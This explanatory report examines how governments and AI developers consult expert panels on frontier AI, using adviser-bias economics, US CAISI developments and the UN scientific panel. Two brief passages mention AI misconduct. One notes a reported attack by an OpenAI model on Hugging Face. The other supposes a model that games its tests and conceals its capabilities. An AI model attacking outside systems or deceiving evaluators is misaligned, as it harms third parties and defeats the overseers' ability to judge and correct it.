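# Do governments and company leaders consult diverse expert panels on AI, and what makes them do so?

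## What consulting an expert panel on AI means

Governments and companies regularly make decisions about artificial intelligence that require technical knowledge, such as whether to release a model, which tests to demand first, and whether to let a hospital or an army use it. An expert panel is a named group of specialists whom a decision-maker asks for advice on such decisions, either as a standing body or for one task. A leader can instead ask only two trusted people. How widely leaders consult depends on incentives as much as on knowledge.

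The choice of whom to consult matters most with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few people know the important facts about these models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. A minister may never learn the facts without asking the developer, but one who asks only the developer is taking advice from people with a stake in the answer. Economists have built formal models of this problem. They call it adviser bias, meaning the difference between the decision an adviser wants and the one that is best for the person advised.

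### Four kinds of diversity

A panel's members can differ in discipline, employer, country and their view of the question. Machine-learning researchers from many countries may still know little about hospitals. Members with different employers are less likely to share a stake in the answer, and including members from different countries brings in people affected by models built abroad under foreign laws. Even colleagues with the same training can disagree. Bommasani (2025), in the position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that some experts expect AI to displace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology.

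A panel can draw on different fields and still lack other kinds of diversity. In October 2026 US President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to advise him on AI. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They could loosely be called specialists in very different fields, but all four are officials of one administration.

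Rules for appointing panel members can easily leave out diversity of view, which a list of members does not show. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, chooses its authors for their expertise and for a balance of region, gender, institution and discipline. According to Bommasani, it deals with differences of view later, by describing rival interpretations in the text and attaching dissenting comments.

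### Channels of advice

Leaders hear from experts through at least eight channels, and only some of these are panels.

A standing panel remains in place between decisions. The European Union's Scientific Panel, for example, can send regulators a formal alert about an EU-level risk, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act. A temporary task force works to a deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

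In a hearing, legislators question witnesses, usually in public. A request for public comment lets anyone write in, and the body that made the request decides what to do with the replies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts, includes a summary of such comments, several of which questioned the state government's technical expertise.

An in-house technical institute employs testers as government staff. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. An outside evaluator does similar work independently of the government and the developer. One, METR, has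 about 30 staff and focuses on what AI systems might do when they act on their own. Some outside evaluators are embedded, meaning they work inside an AI company with access to its models and staff.

A company council is a group of outsiders whom a developer appoints to advise its leaders, and the developer controls what they see. Private meetings tend to leave the least documentation. Trump announced his task force the week after he met the heads of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The timing is consistent with the meeting having influenced his decision but does not establish that it did.

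Standing panels, task forces and company councils can all be expert panels in the strict sense. The other channels matter because leaders may get good advice through them without having a panel, or may rely on them more than on the panel they have.

### Who holds the facts

Information asymmetry means that one side knows things the other side needs and cannot easily check. In AI, the side that knows more is usually the developer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, companies largely keep private the data behind their models, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. They have some legitimate reasons, such as security and the protection of intellectual property, but withholding details of training data can also conceal the use of unlicensed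 work. Outsiders cannot get this information by building a comparable model, because one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have stronger systems in-house than the public can use.

At a House science committee hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte argued for a better-funded CAISI by citing an attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, an open-source AI company. His source was OpenAI's own disclosure from the day before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His case for independent testing therefore relied on what the developer had chosen to report.

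More disclosure would solve only part of this problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates missing information, which a company could provide, from a gap in ability, where the overseer cannot judge the system even with full documentation. A model that can game its tests and conceal what it can do produces the second problem. The paper borrows a distinction from Collins and Evans. Interactional expertise is enough to talk credibly with developers, while contributory expertise is the ability to do the work oneself. AI governance now relies on interactional expertise, and the paper claims that this starts to become inadequate as systems grow more capable. If so, a panel needs members who have built such systems. Many people with that experience have worked for a developer, so excluding developers' people would make the panel less competent.

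Governments could hire such people themselves, and they struggle to. *Regulating AI Agents* compares base pay for senior technical roles:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR (technical roles) | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, some above $724,000 |

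The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with very different jobs. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. In the United States, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, while FedScoop quotes Obernolte as saying it needs closer to $100 million a year. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

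CAISI's leadership has also been unsteady. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House removed one head four days into the job in April 2026, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. By November the centre had been renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were by then reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Elizabeth Kelly, an earlier director, claimed in a departing statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that no other group in the US government matched the centre's technical skill. She may have overstated this, since she was praising a group she had led. But if she was even roughly right, trouble in this one small office leaves the US government short of technical advice that does not come from industry.

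An agency that lacks expertise tends to get it from the companies it regulates. This can lead to regulatory capture, where policy serves the industry instead of the public. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge needed for detailed rules and should mostly leave AI to existing general law. His argument seems stronger against detailed rules than against seeking advice, because judging whether existing law covers a technology also requires knowing a good deal about it.

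Even a well-staffed ministry would have trouble finding out what researchers agree on. Bommasani found many mechanisms for producing evidence, a few for synthesising it and none for forming a consensus on what it means for policy, though he was writing before the UN set up its scientific panel on AI. His example of missing consensus is the rule that a model falls under regulation once its training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Some researchers support such thresholds, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others accept them only in combination with other measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a partial counterexample, since it records agreement among researchers across the world, but on what to study, which is easier to agree on than what to require.

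### Five questions to ask of any consultation

"The government consulted experts" can describe very different events. Five questions separate them:

1. Did the decision-maker convene a panel?
2. Who sat on it?
3. Did the decision-maker ask it before deciding, and give it the facts?
4. Did the decision-maker answer it in public?
5. Did the decision change?

In an invented case, a health minister must decide whether public hospitals may use a frontier model to sort emergency patients. She appoints doctors, a nurse, a statistician, a security engineer and a lawyer, from four countries and four employers. Some are keen on medical AI and others are openly sceptical. She does well on the first two questions, but she agreed the contract with the developer a month before the panel first met, and the panel gets the company's short public summary instead of its test results. The panel recommends a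 six-month trial in two hospitals. The ministry publishes no response and starts using the model in every public hospital on the date set in the contract.

Her press office can still truthfully say that she consulted a diverse international panel. This is symbolic use of expertise, which means consulting experts to gain legitimacy or to support a decision already made. A duty to answer is a rule that the decision-maker must accept advice or give public reasons for rejecting it. Such a rule would have obliged her to explain herself, but it would not have given the panel the test results.

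The fifth question needs careful interpretation because a panel can be worthwhile without changing a decision, as when it examines a sound plan and endorses it. A decision can also change after advice for unrelated reasons, such as a lawsuit or an election. An unchanged decision is a bad sign mainly when the panel advised against it and the decision-makers didn't explain why they kept it.

### The case for asking few people

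Leaders who consult narrowly often have honest reasons, and speed is the most obvious. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Broad consultation is also slow. The first edition of their report took over a hundred people many months. Some decisions must be made within days. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have done its testing only days before the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models in 2026, and with little effect on the outcome. Nobody can recruit a panel that quickly. A standing panel that already knows the subject might manage, so the need for speed is a stronger argument against temporary panels than against panels in general.

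Secrecy is harder to get around. Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the testing takes place in classified settings. Each additional person who sees the results could leak them. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states hesitate to reveal where they deploy AI, and developers face commercial and contractual pressure to keep quiet about failures. People can also use secrecy to gain control. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments as national-security concerns grew, and some officials saw the order as a bid for more say over testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A government can give outside panel members security clearance, but that takes time and rules out some candidates, probably foreign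 ones most of all.

Another objection is that a large panel can blur responsibility if a minister hides behind it. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), public bodies swing between using AI too little and experimenting without control when senior officials' duties remain diffuse, and a government cannot shift its responsibility onto vendors. But this worry is about who decides, and a panel that only advises does not change that. A simpler objection is that panels take time away from testing, because the people best able to advise on frontier models are already in short supply as testers.

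Finally, a panel may not settle disagreements among experts. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's long effort, and that people who differ on fundamentals can still agree on things like better measurement. He concedes that a process aimed at consensus tends to favour outcomes members can agree on and to play down extreme possibilities, and extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most. A leader worried about a small chance of disaster might therefore learn more from three separate conversations than from one agreed text. A panel can avoid this by reporting its disagreement openly, but the leader must then choose between experts, and leaders often consult a panel to avoid that choice.

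## Why leaders seek or avoid advice: models and a worked example

A leader choosing between experts usually knows less than any of them, but she can often see what each stands to gain. Economists have worked out how much an adviser's stake in the decision limits what he can credibly tell her, and when a second adviser helps. Similar calculations give a rough estimate of what advice is worth, which she can compare with the cost of getting it. Political scientists add less admirable motives, such as consulting experts for show.

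### One adviser with a stake in the answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser knows a fact that the leader needs. He sends her a message that takes him no money or effort to send and that she cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. She then makes a decision that affects them both, and she cannot commit in advance to how she will respond to his message.

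Suppose a minister decides what share of a country's public bodies may use a new AI system, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The right share depends on how safe the system is. Before she hears any advice, she thinks every share is equally likely to be right (a uniform state, in economists' terms). Her loss is the square of the distance between her decision and the right one (a quadratic loss), so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Her adviser works for the developer. He knows the right share but always wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, b (his bias), and she knows this.

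The minister cannot rely on the adviser to report the exact number honestly, even when b is only 0.1. If she believed any number he gave, he would say 0.6 whenever the right number was 0.5. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and they would never settle on a way of reporting exact numbers that she could trust.

A vaguer message can work. Suppose he says only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. If she believes him, her best response to "low" is the middle of the low range, 0.15, and her best response to "high" is 0.65. When the right number is 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Below 0.3 he prefers her response to "low", and above it he prefers her response to "high". He would still like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" when the number is low would exaggerate more than he wants.

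Sobel and Crawford showed that in every equilibrium of their model, meaning every outcome where neither side gains by acting differently, the adviser divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof but supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

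For the uniform and quadratic case, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the intervals from the adviser's indifference at each cut-off. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. With N messages, the nth cut-off then lies at

n/N − 2n(N − n)b.

The lowest cut-off (n = 1) must be above zero, so 1/N must exceed 2(N − 1)b. Multiplying both sides by N gives 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this condition is the maximum number of distinct messages the adviser can credibly send.

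| Bias b | Credible messages | Cut-offs | Leader's remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing said) | none | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.008 |

The remaining variance is the minister's average squared error when she makes the best decision she can with the advice she has heard. With no advice, it is 1/12, or 0.083. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 reduces it by more than half. An adviser with a bias of 0.25 wants a decision only a quarter of the scale away from hers, but he does not reduce it at all, however much he knows.

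The intervals are shorter at the low end, so the minister learns more when an adviser who profits from wide use says "low" than when that adviser says "high". This fits people's habit of trusting statements made against the speaker's own interest. The adviser is also worse off because of his own bias. His average loss is the minister's remaining variance plus b squared, which comes to 0.041 when b is 0.1. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, his loss would be 0.01. A developer might therefore gain by letting outsiders check its claims.

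These figures are upper limits. There is always another equilibrium where the adviser says nothing meaningful because he knows the minister will ignore him. Sobel and Crawford thought it natural to focus on the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky cites later work that gives this some formal support, but a real minister and adviser may not reach it.

The model implies that if a leader can ask only one person, and the candidates all know the same things, she should choose the one whose aims are closest to hers. A leader who asks only trusted friends may therefore be acting sensibly. But candidates rarely know the same things. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies a leader choosing between a like-minded adviser, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with her own, and a more biased adviser, whose information is new or more precise. With frontier AI,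 this choice is often hard because many of the best-informed people work for the developers.

She can sometimes get around it by asking for evidence she can check. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, where an adviser cannot send a message the facts do not support. If the minister knows that a company has test results it could show her, she can treat a refusal as bad news.

It may also help to ask for comparisons. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The buyer would never believe him if he said both were excellent, but she can believe him about which is better, since he gains equally from selling either. His honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides benefit. By the same reasoning, a developer's staff might be poor judges of whether their model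 is safe enough but still help identify the weaker of two safeguards. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could distort the comparison.

### Adding a second adviser

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the model to two experts. Both know the truth exactly, and each knows the other's bias. They speak in turn and in public, and then the leader decides. Because both have the same information, the second expert can help only by changing what the first one says.

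If both experts want to pull the leader in the same direction, the second one is useless. Krishna and Morgan give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9:

| Whom the leader hears | Remaining variance |
|---|---|
| The less biased expert only | 0.0083 |
| The more biased expert only | 0.0332 |
| Both, neither knowing of the other | 0.0081 |
| Both, each knowing of the other, at best | 0.0247 |

A second opinion would help the leader slightly if the experts didn't know about each other. When they do know, she does about three times worse by listening to both than by listening only to the less biased one. Exaggerating is safer for them because an expert who overstates a little can count on the other to back him up. The leader can avoid this harm by ignoring the more biased expert, but adding him never helps her when the experts know about each other.

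Choosing panel members from different employers does not help much when the whole industry has the same interest in the question. A panel with one member from each of five AI companies, for example, might have a single bias if all five companies want a light rule.

Opposed experts can do much better. Suppose a cautious expert, who wants fewer public bodies to use the system, speaks before an eager one with an upward bias of 0.1. The minister follows the cautious expert's number unless the eager expert names one at least 0.2 higher, in which case she follows the eager expert. If the right number is 0.5, the eager expert wants 0.6. If the cautious expert honestly says 0.5, the eager expert can only move the decision to 0.7 or more, which is no closer to what he wants, so he agrees. If the cautious expert says 0.45 instead, the eager expert will move the decision to 0.65, which is further from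 the cautious expert's goal than the 0.5 he would have got by telling the truth.

This works whenever the right number is below 0.8. Above that, the eager expert's threat would require a decision greater than 1, the top of the scale, so the minister learns only that the number is high. Her remaining variance falls below 0.001, compared with 0.031 with the eager expert alone. The arrangement works however biased the cautious expert is. It fails if the eager expert's bias is half the scale or more, because he would then always prefer the maximum to the right number. Krishna and Morgan call such experts extremists, and they prove that two opposed extremists convey nothing, which they call the crossfire effect after an American television debate programme. When only one expert is an extremist, the moderate has to speak second.

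The published version of *A model of expertise* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2001) adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. A leader who follows this model would therefore pick panel members from opposite sides, avoid having only extremists, and let them answer each other. Meeting the experts privately, one at a time, would lose most of the benefit because they couldn't respond to each other.

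The advice to pick opposing experts depends on an assumption about the leader, though. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a later article in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, reaches nearly the reverse conclusion. In its model, a second expert can help even when he is at least as biased as the first, and the leader prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. The likely reason is that under delegation the leader can commit to a rule beforehand, which Wolitzky notes makes more outcomes possible. In the cheap-talk models, she does whatever seems best after hearing the advice, and the experts exploit this. Most ministers and chief executives don't commit to a rule, so Krishna and Morgan's version seems closer to ordinary consultation. A body with a fixed legal procedure for using advice might be closer to the delegation model.

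### Advisers who have to look for the answer, and advisers who please

All these experts already know the truth. Real panel members often have to find it, which takes effort the leader cannot see. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how she can get them to search properly when she can reward them only according to the final decision.

Suppose a company can release a model, cancel it or keep it in limited testing. It releases the model if it has only evidence in favour, cancels it if it has only evidence against, and continues testing if it has both or neither. A single investigator looking for both kinds of evidence is hard to motivate. If the company rewards him when testing continues, it may be rewarding him for doing nothing. If it rewards him only when it releases or cancels the model, he has a reason to stop once he finds evidence for release, because evidence against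 would keep the model in testing and lose him the reward. With two investigators, the company can reward one when it releases the model and the other when it cancels. Each then has a reason to search hard for evidence on his own side and to expose what the other leaves out.

This is an argument for giving panel members opposing roles even when they have no strong views of their own. A company might ask one team to argue for releasing a model and another to try to break it. However, each advocate then has a reason to hide evidence that hurts their case, so both need to be capable. The arrangement would work poorly if a well-funded industry advocate faced one part-time academic.

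The economist Canice Prendergast described a different danger in *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993). A boss who cannot observe the truth directly may judge an employee by whether his report matches her opinion. This can be a reasonable test, since two people who are both usually right will usually agree. But it gives the employee an incentive to find out what she thinks and repeat it.

If an adviser wants to please the leader, she can get more honest advice by keeping her hunch to herself. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely, the leader's hunch is right 70% of the time, the adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. An adviser who does not know her hunch agrees with her 62% of the time by reporting his evidence honestly and 38% of the time by reporting the opposite, so honesty is his best way to please her. If he learns her hunch first, he can agree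 with her every time, and she learns nothing from him. In Prendergast's model, the firm can get more honest reports by tying pay less closely to the boss's evaluation, though employees then have less reason to work hard.

A panel should therefore include people who do not depend on the leader for their next appointment, and she should keep her opinion to herself until they have reported. She also has some reason to collect members' views separately. Krishna and Morgan mention work by Ottaviani and Sorensen on experts who care only about being proved right. When such experts speak in turn, later ones may ignore their own information and follow earlier ones to look correct. But keeping members apart loses the benefit of letting opponents answer each other. A panel could get some of both benefits by having members write down their judgements first and debate them afterwards.

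### What a panel is worth to the person who convenes it

None of this explains why a leader would skip advice that is honest and good. An example with invented numbers shows how she might. The head of an AI company must decide whether to launch a model that has a 0.2 probability of being unsafe. If she launches, she gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 20 if it is not. If she does not launch, she gets nothing. Without advice she launches, because her expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

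She could first ask a panel that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. It will give four kinds of answer:

| Model | Panel's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "Safe" | 0.64 |
| Safe | "Unsafe" | 0.16 |
| Unsafe | "Unsafe" | 0.16 |
| Unsafe | "Safe" | 0.04 |

After a warning, the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A launch would then lose her 5 on average, so she calls it off. If she launches only when the panel says "safe", she expects 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 5.6. The panel is therefore worth 5.6 − 4 = 1.6.

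An unsafe launch also causes the public a loss of 100, which she does not bear. For her and the public together, launching without advice is worth 4 − 0.2 × 100 = −16, and following the panel is worth 5.6 − 0.04 × 100 = 1.6. The panel therefore improves their combined outcome by 17.6, of which she receives less than a tenth. Most of that gain comes from preventing a launch that she already knew enough to reject, had she counted the public's losses. Someone who gave both sides equal weight would not launch without advice, so the panel would be worth only 1.6 to that person.

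Suppose that asking the panel causes a delay, which lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and that any warning becomes public, which lowers it by another 3 through lost customers and embarrassment. The panel warns 32% of the time, so she expects to lose 0.96 from warnings. By asking, she would lose 1.96 in total and gain 1.6, so she does not ask, which is in her own interest. If she could keep the warning secret, she would lose only the 1 from the delay and come out 0.6 ahead. This is a reason to expect leaders to prefer confidential panels to public ones.

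Liability can change her decision. Suppose a court would make her pay 30 more after an unsafe launch, raising her loss to 50. Launching without advice is now worth 8 − 10 = −2, so she would rather not launch. Following the panel is worth 6.4 − 0.04 × 50 = 4.4, well above the 1.96 that asking costs, so she consults.

Too much liability can discourage consultation. With the same costs, she asks the panel if the added liability is between about 2 and 91. If she had to pay the public's whole loss of 100, the panel would be worth only 1.6 to her, less than it costs, so she would drop the launch without consulting it. This would keep the public safe, but some good models would never be released.

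Her choice can also depend on how accurate the panel is. A panel that is right two thirds of the time is worth nothing to her, because even after a warning she would do no better by cancelling than by launching. A panel that is right 80% of the time is worth consulting only if it is quick or discreet, while one that is right 83% of the time is just worth the full cost of 1.96. The example shows how these factors combine, but not how often real leaders are in this position.

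In the model, diversity of discipline matters because it can make a panel more accurate. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time are no better than one if they have the same training and make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This more accurate panel is worth about 1.2 more to the leader, and about 3.1 more to her and the public together. Because she gets only part of the benefit, even a leader who does consult has too little reason to choose a diverse panel. Laws that require an outside audit address this by taking the choice away from her.

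### Consulting for show

In the example the leader asks because the answer might change what she does. The sociologist Carol Weiss pointed out in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that this is only one way to use expertise, and not a very common one. Officials also use research as ammunition for a position they already hold. Sometimes they commission it to delay, so they can tell critics a study is under way. At other times ideas from research gradually change how officials think about a problem, though no one could trace any single decision to a study. Weiss saw nothing improper in using research as ammunition, as long as nobody distorted the findings and the other side had access to them.

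Christina Boswell, a political scientist who studied immigration policy, distinguished two symbolic uses of expertise in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). Expertise can legitimise an organisation by making it look competent to decide, whatever it decides. It can also substantiate a particular policy by making the case for it more authoritative. In instrumental use, by contrast, the organisation wants the advice for its content. A company council, such as OpenAI's on well-being, could serve any of these purposes, and outsiders could not tell which from its membership.

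Boswell's distinction implies that a ministry's reason for seeking advice will affect how it behaves. A ministry that wants the content will ask a specific question early, give the panel its data and circulate the report among the staff who do the work. If it wants legitimacy, it will care more about famous members and a public launch, and may pay little attention to the report's content. If it wants support for a policy, it will choose members whose conclusions it can predict and quote the parts of the report it likes. On this account, even a very diverse and eminent panel could be a warning sign if the ministry has not given it a question.

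Some evidence from the United States fits a mixture of these motives. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. But an agency that cites a comment and explains why it disagrees is also doing what a duty to answer would require. The figure does not distinguish bad advice that an agency rightly rejected from good advice that it never considered.

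Experts have their own motives. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished several roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007), two of which apply when people disagree about values and the facts are uncertain. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and uses evidence to narrow the options in its favour. An honest broker tries to widen the range of options, or at least clarify it, and leaves the decision to the politician. Tran and colleagues apply both types to people who send written comments on AI rules. In that setting, an honest broker would introduce evidence that represents diverse views.

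Pielke did not object to open advocacy. He worried more about advocates who claim to report only the science, because the listener then does not know to discount what they say. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, she has the wrong value of b, the adviser's bias. He also thought that a varied committee could act as an honest broker more easily than one person. Krishna and Morgan's result gives that some support, since two moderate advocates on opposite sides can together inform a leader almost as well as a neutral expert. But the leader in their model only picks a point on a line. If every panel member argues about when to release a model, and nobody mentions releasing a smaller one, hearing two sides does not help her see the missing option.

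### Preferring not to know

Free information can hurt a leader if other people know she has it, though it never hurts someone who decides alone and unobserved, since that person can ignore it. Economists and sociologists use the term "strategic ignorance" for avoiding knowledge to prevent this harm.

The launch example shows how this happens if the possible gain is larger. Suppose a safe launch brings the leader 30 instead of 10, an unsafe one still loses her 20, and advice is free. She would launch even after a warning, because her expected result would still be positive, so the panel is worth nothing to her. Now suppose the law adds a penalty of 30 only if she launches after a warning and harm follows. She would then hold back after a warning, so she expects 18.4 with a panel and 20 without one. She would therefore give up as much as 1.6 to avoid the panel, even though its advice is free.

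If the law instead adds the same 30 to her loss after any unsafe launch, whether or not someone warned her, she expects 17.2 with the panel and 14 without it, so she wants the advice. Leaders have a reason to avoid learning about risks when a rule punishes them only for harm they knew might happen, but not when it punishes them for any harm or for failing to ask. It may still seem unfair to punish someone who had no warning as severely as someone who ignored one, and many legal systems treat knowledge as making an offence worse. Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to avoid advice by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though prosecutors then have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

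Besides fearing blame, leaders may avoid advice because staying uninformed can bring in more political contributions. Cotton and Li (2016), in *Clueless Politicians*, model a politician who chooses how much to learn before interest groups lobby with money. On a range of issues, the politician prefers not to learn the merits of a reform even when learning is free, because the groups then compete harder and contribute more. The model fits countries with large private donations better than others. It implies that cheaper or better experts would not be enough to make such a politician seek advice.

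### Where the models break down

Every model here gives the leader a fixed goal and defines an adviser's bias as the distance from that goal. A minister who faces a new technology may not have a fixed goal. She may not know how many jobs she would trade for better hospitals, or how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely benefit. She may form her view by talking to a varied panel, and then it makes little sense to ask which member was closest to that view beforehand. Weiss's slow kind of influence and Pielke's honest broker fit this situation better than the models do.

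The experts in these models are also better informed than real ones. Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts see the truth perfectly, so a false report stands out, but they acknowledge that real experts' information is neither perfect nor identical. If the two spoke simultaneously instead of in turn, the leader could in theory learn the whole truth by treating any disagreement as proof of dishonesty. Krishna and Morgan note that this fails if the experts' information contains even a tiny error. On the panel of three with independent mistakes, honest members would disagree 48% of the time. People who study frontier AI disagree at least that much, and a leader who treated every disagreement as dishonesty would dismiss good advisers.

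When advisers have imperfect knowledge, the case for a second adviser on the same side is also stronger, because he may know something the first does not. Krishna and Morgan left this out to isolate the effect of strategy. In real cases, nobody can be sure that a panel is right 80% of the time about a kind of system that has never existed before. Nor can anyone be sure exactly how biased each member is, since a disclosure form may not show that a researcher hopes for a job at an AI company.

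### Predictions that evidence can test

The models and the political accounts still lead to expectations that could turn out to be wrong:

1. Leaders pick advisers whose aims are close to theirs, even when people further away know more.
2. Adding members who share an interest changes a panel's advice very little, while adding a moderate opponent changes it noticeably.
3. Leaders ask more often when they would pay for the harm themselves, and less often when delay is expensive or a warning would become public.
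4. Advisers who know the leader's opinion and depend on her for reappointment agree with her more often than advisers who don't.
5. When a consultation is symbolic, the leader announces it prominently, asks late, shares few facts and makes the decision she had already planned.
6. Penalties that apply only to known risks reduce the amount of advice leaders seek or write down, while penalties for the harm itself, or duties to ask, increase it.

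## What broad consultation takes: evidence from panels already running

Leaders who consult only a few people often object that a broad panel would be slow and expensive, and that its members might never agree. Several large panels have now published enough work to test these objections. The UN's scientific panel on AI is the most useful case because its members come from all over the world and its public record is long.

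### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. Its members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI but do not recommend policies. They must report to the Assembly each year and can add shorter briefs on single topics.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Assembly creates the panel | 26 August 2025 |
| Open call for candidates | 25 September to 31 October 2025 |
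| Assembly appoints the members | 12 February 2026 |
| First meeting | 3 March 2026 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 |
| First thematic brief | 21 September 2026 |
| First full annual report | due in 2027 |

Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied to join the UN's AI panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The telecommunications agency ITU, the cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants, as Secretary-General António Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He then proposed a single list of 40 people. The criteria were expertise, a spread of disciplines, a balance of region and gender, and "due consideration" to governments' nominees, with at most two members of any nationality. Many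 applicants may have been unqualified, but the UN needed only about one in 65 of them to fill the panel.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Since the panel cannot regulate anything, a better list of experts would probably not have won her vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

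Despite the American objection, two of the panel's 40 members are US nationals, because members serve in a personal capacity. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and 37 nationalities, but it is less geographically spread out than those nationalities suggest. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the member from Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon, those from Senegal and Latvia teach at Princeton, and the one from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis. Including the two Americans, six members have their main post at an American university. Most members are computer scientists or AI researchers. The panel also includes a philosopher, a physician, a specialist in children's rights and a journalist, but only one member's biography mentions a career as an economist, though AI's effect on jobs is one of the questions governments care about most.

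*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and a council of 40 member states that could amend and approve the annual report. Governments instead let people with industry jobs join the panel, and they gave no council of states the power to approve the report.

### Time, people and money

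The members had about four months between their first meeting and the deadline. They elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and divided into seven working groups. Each member ranked the groups and chose where to contribute, and anyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, dealt with urgent decisions. Bengio told the General Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

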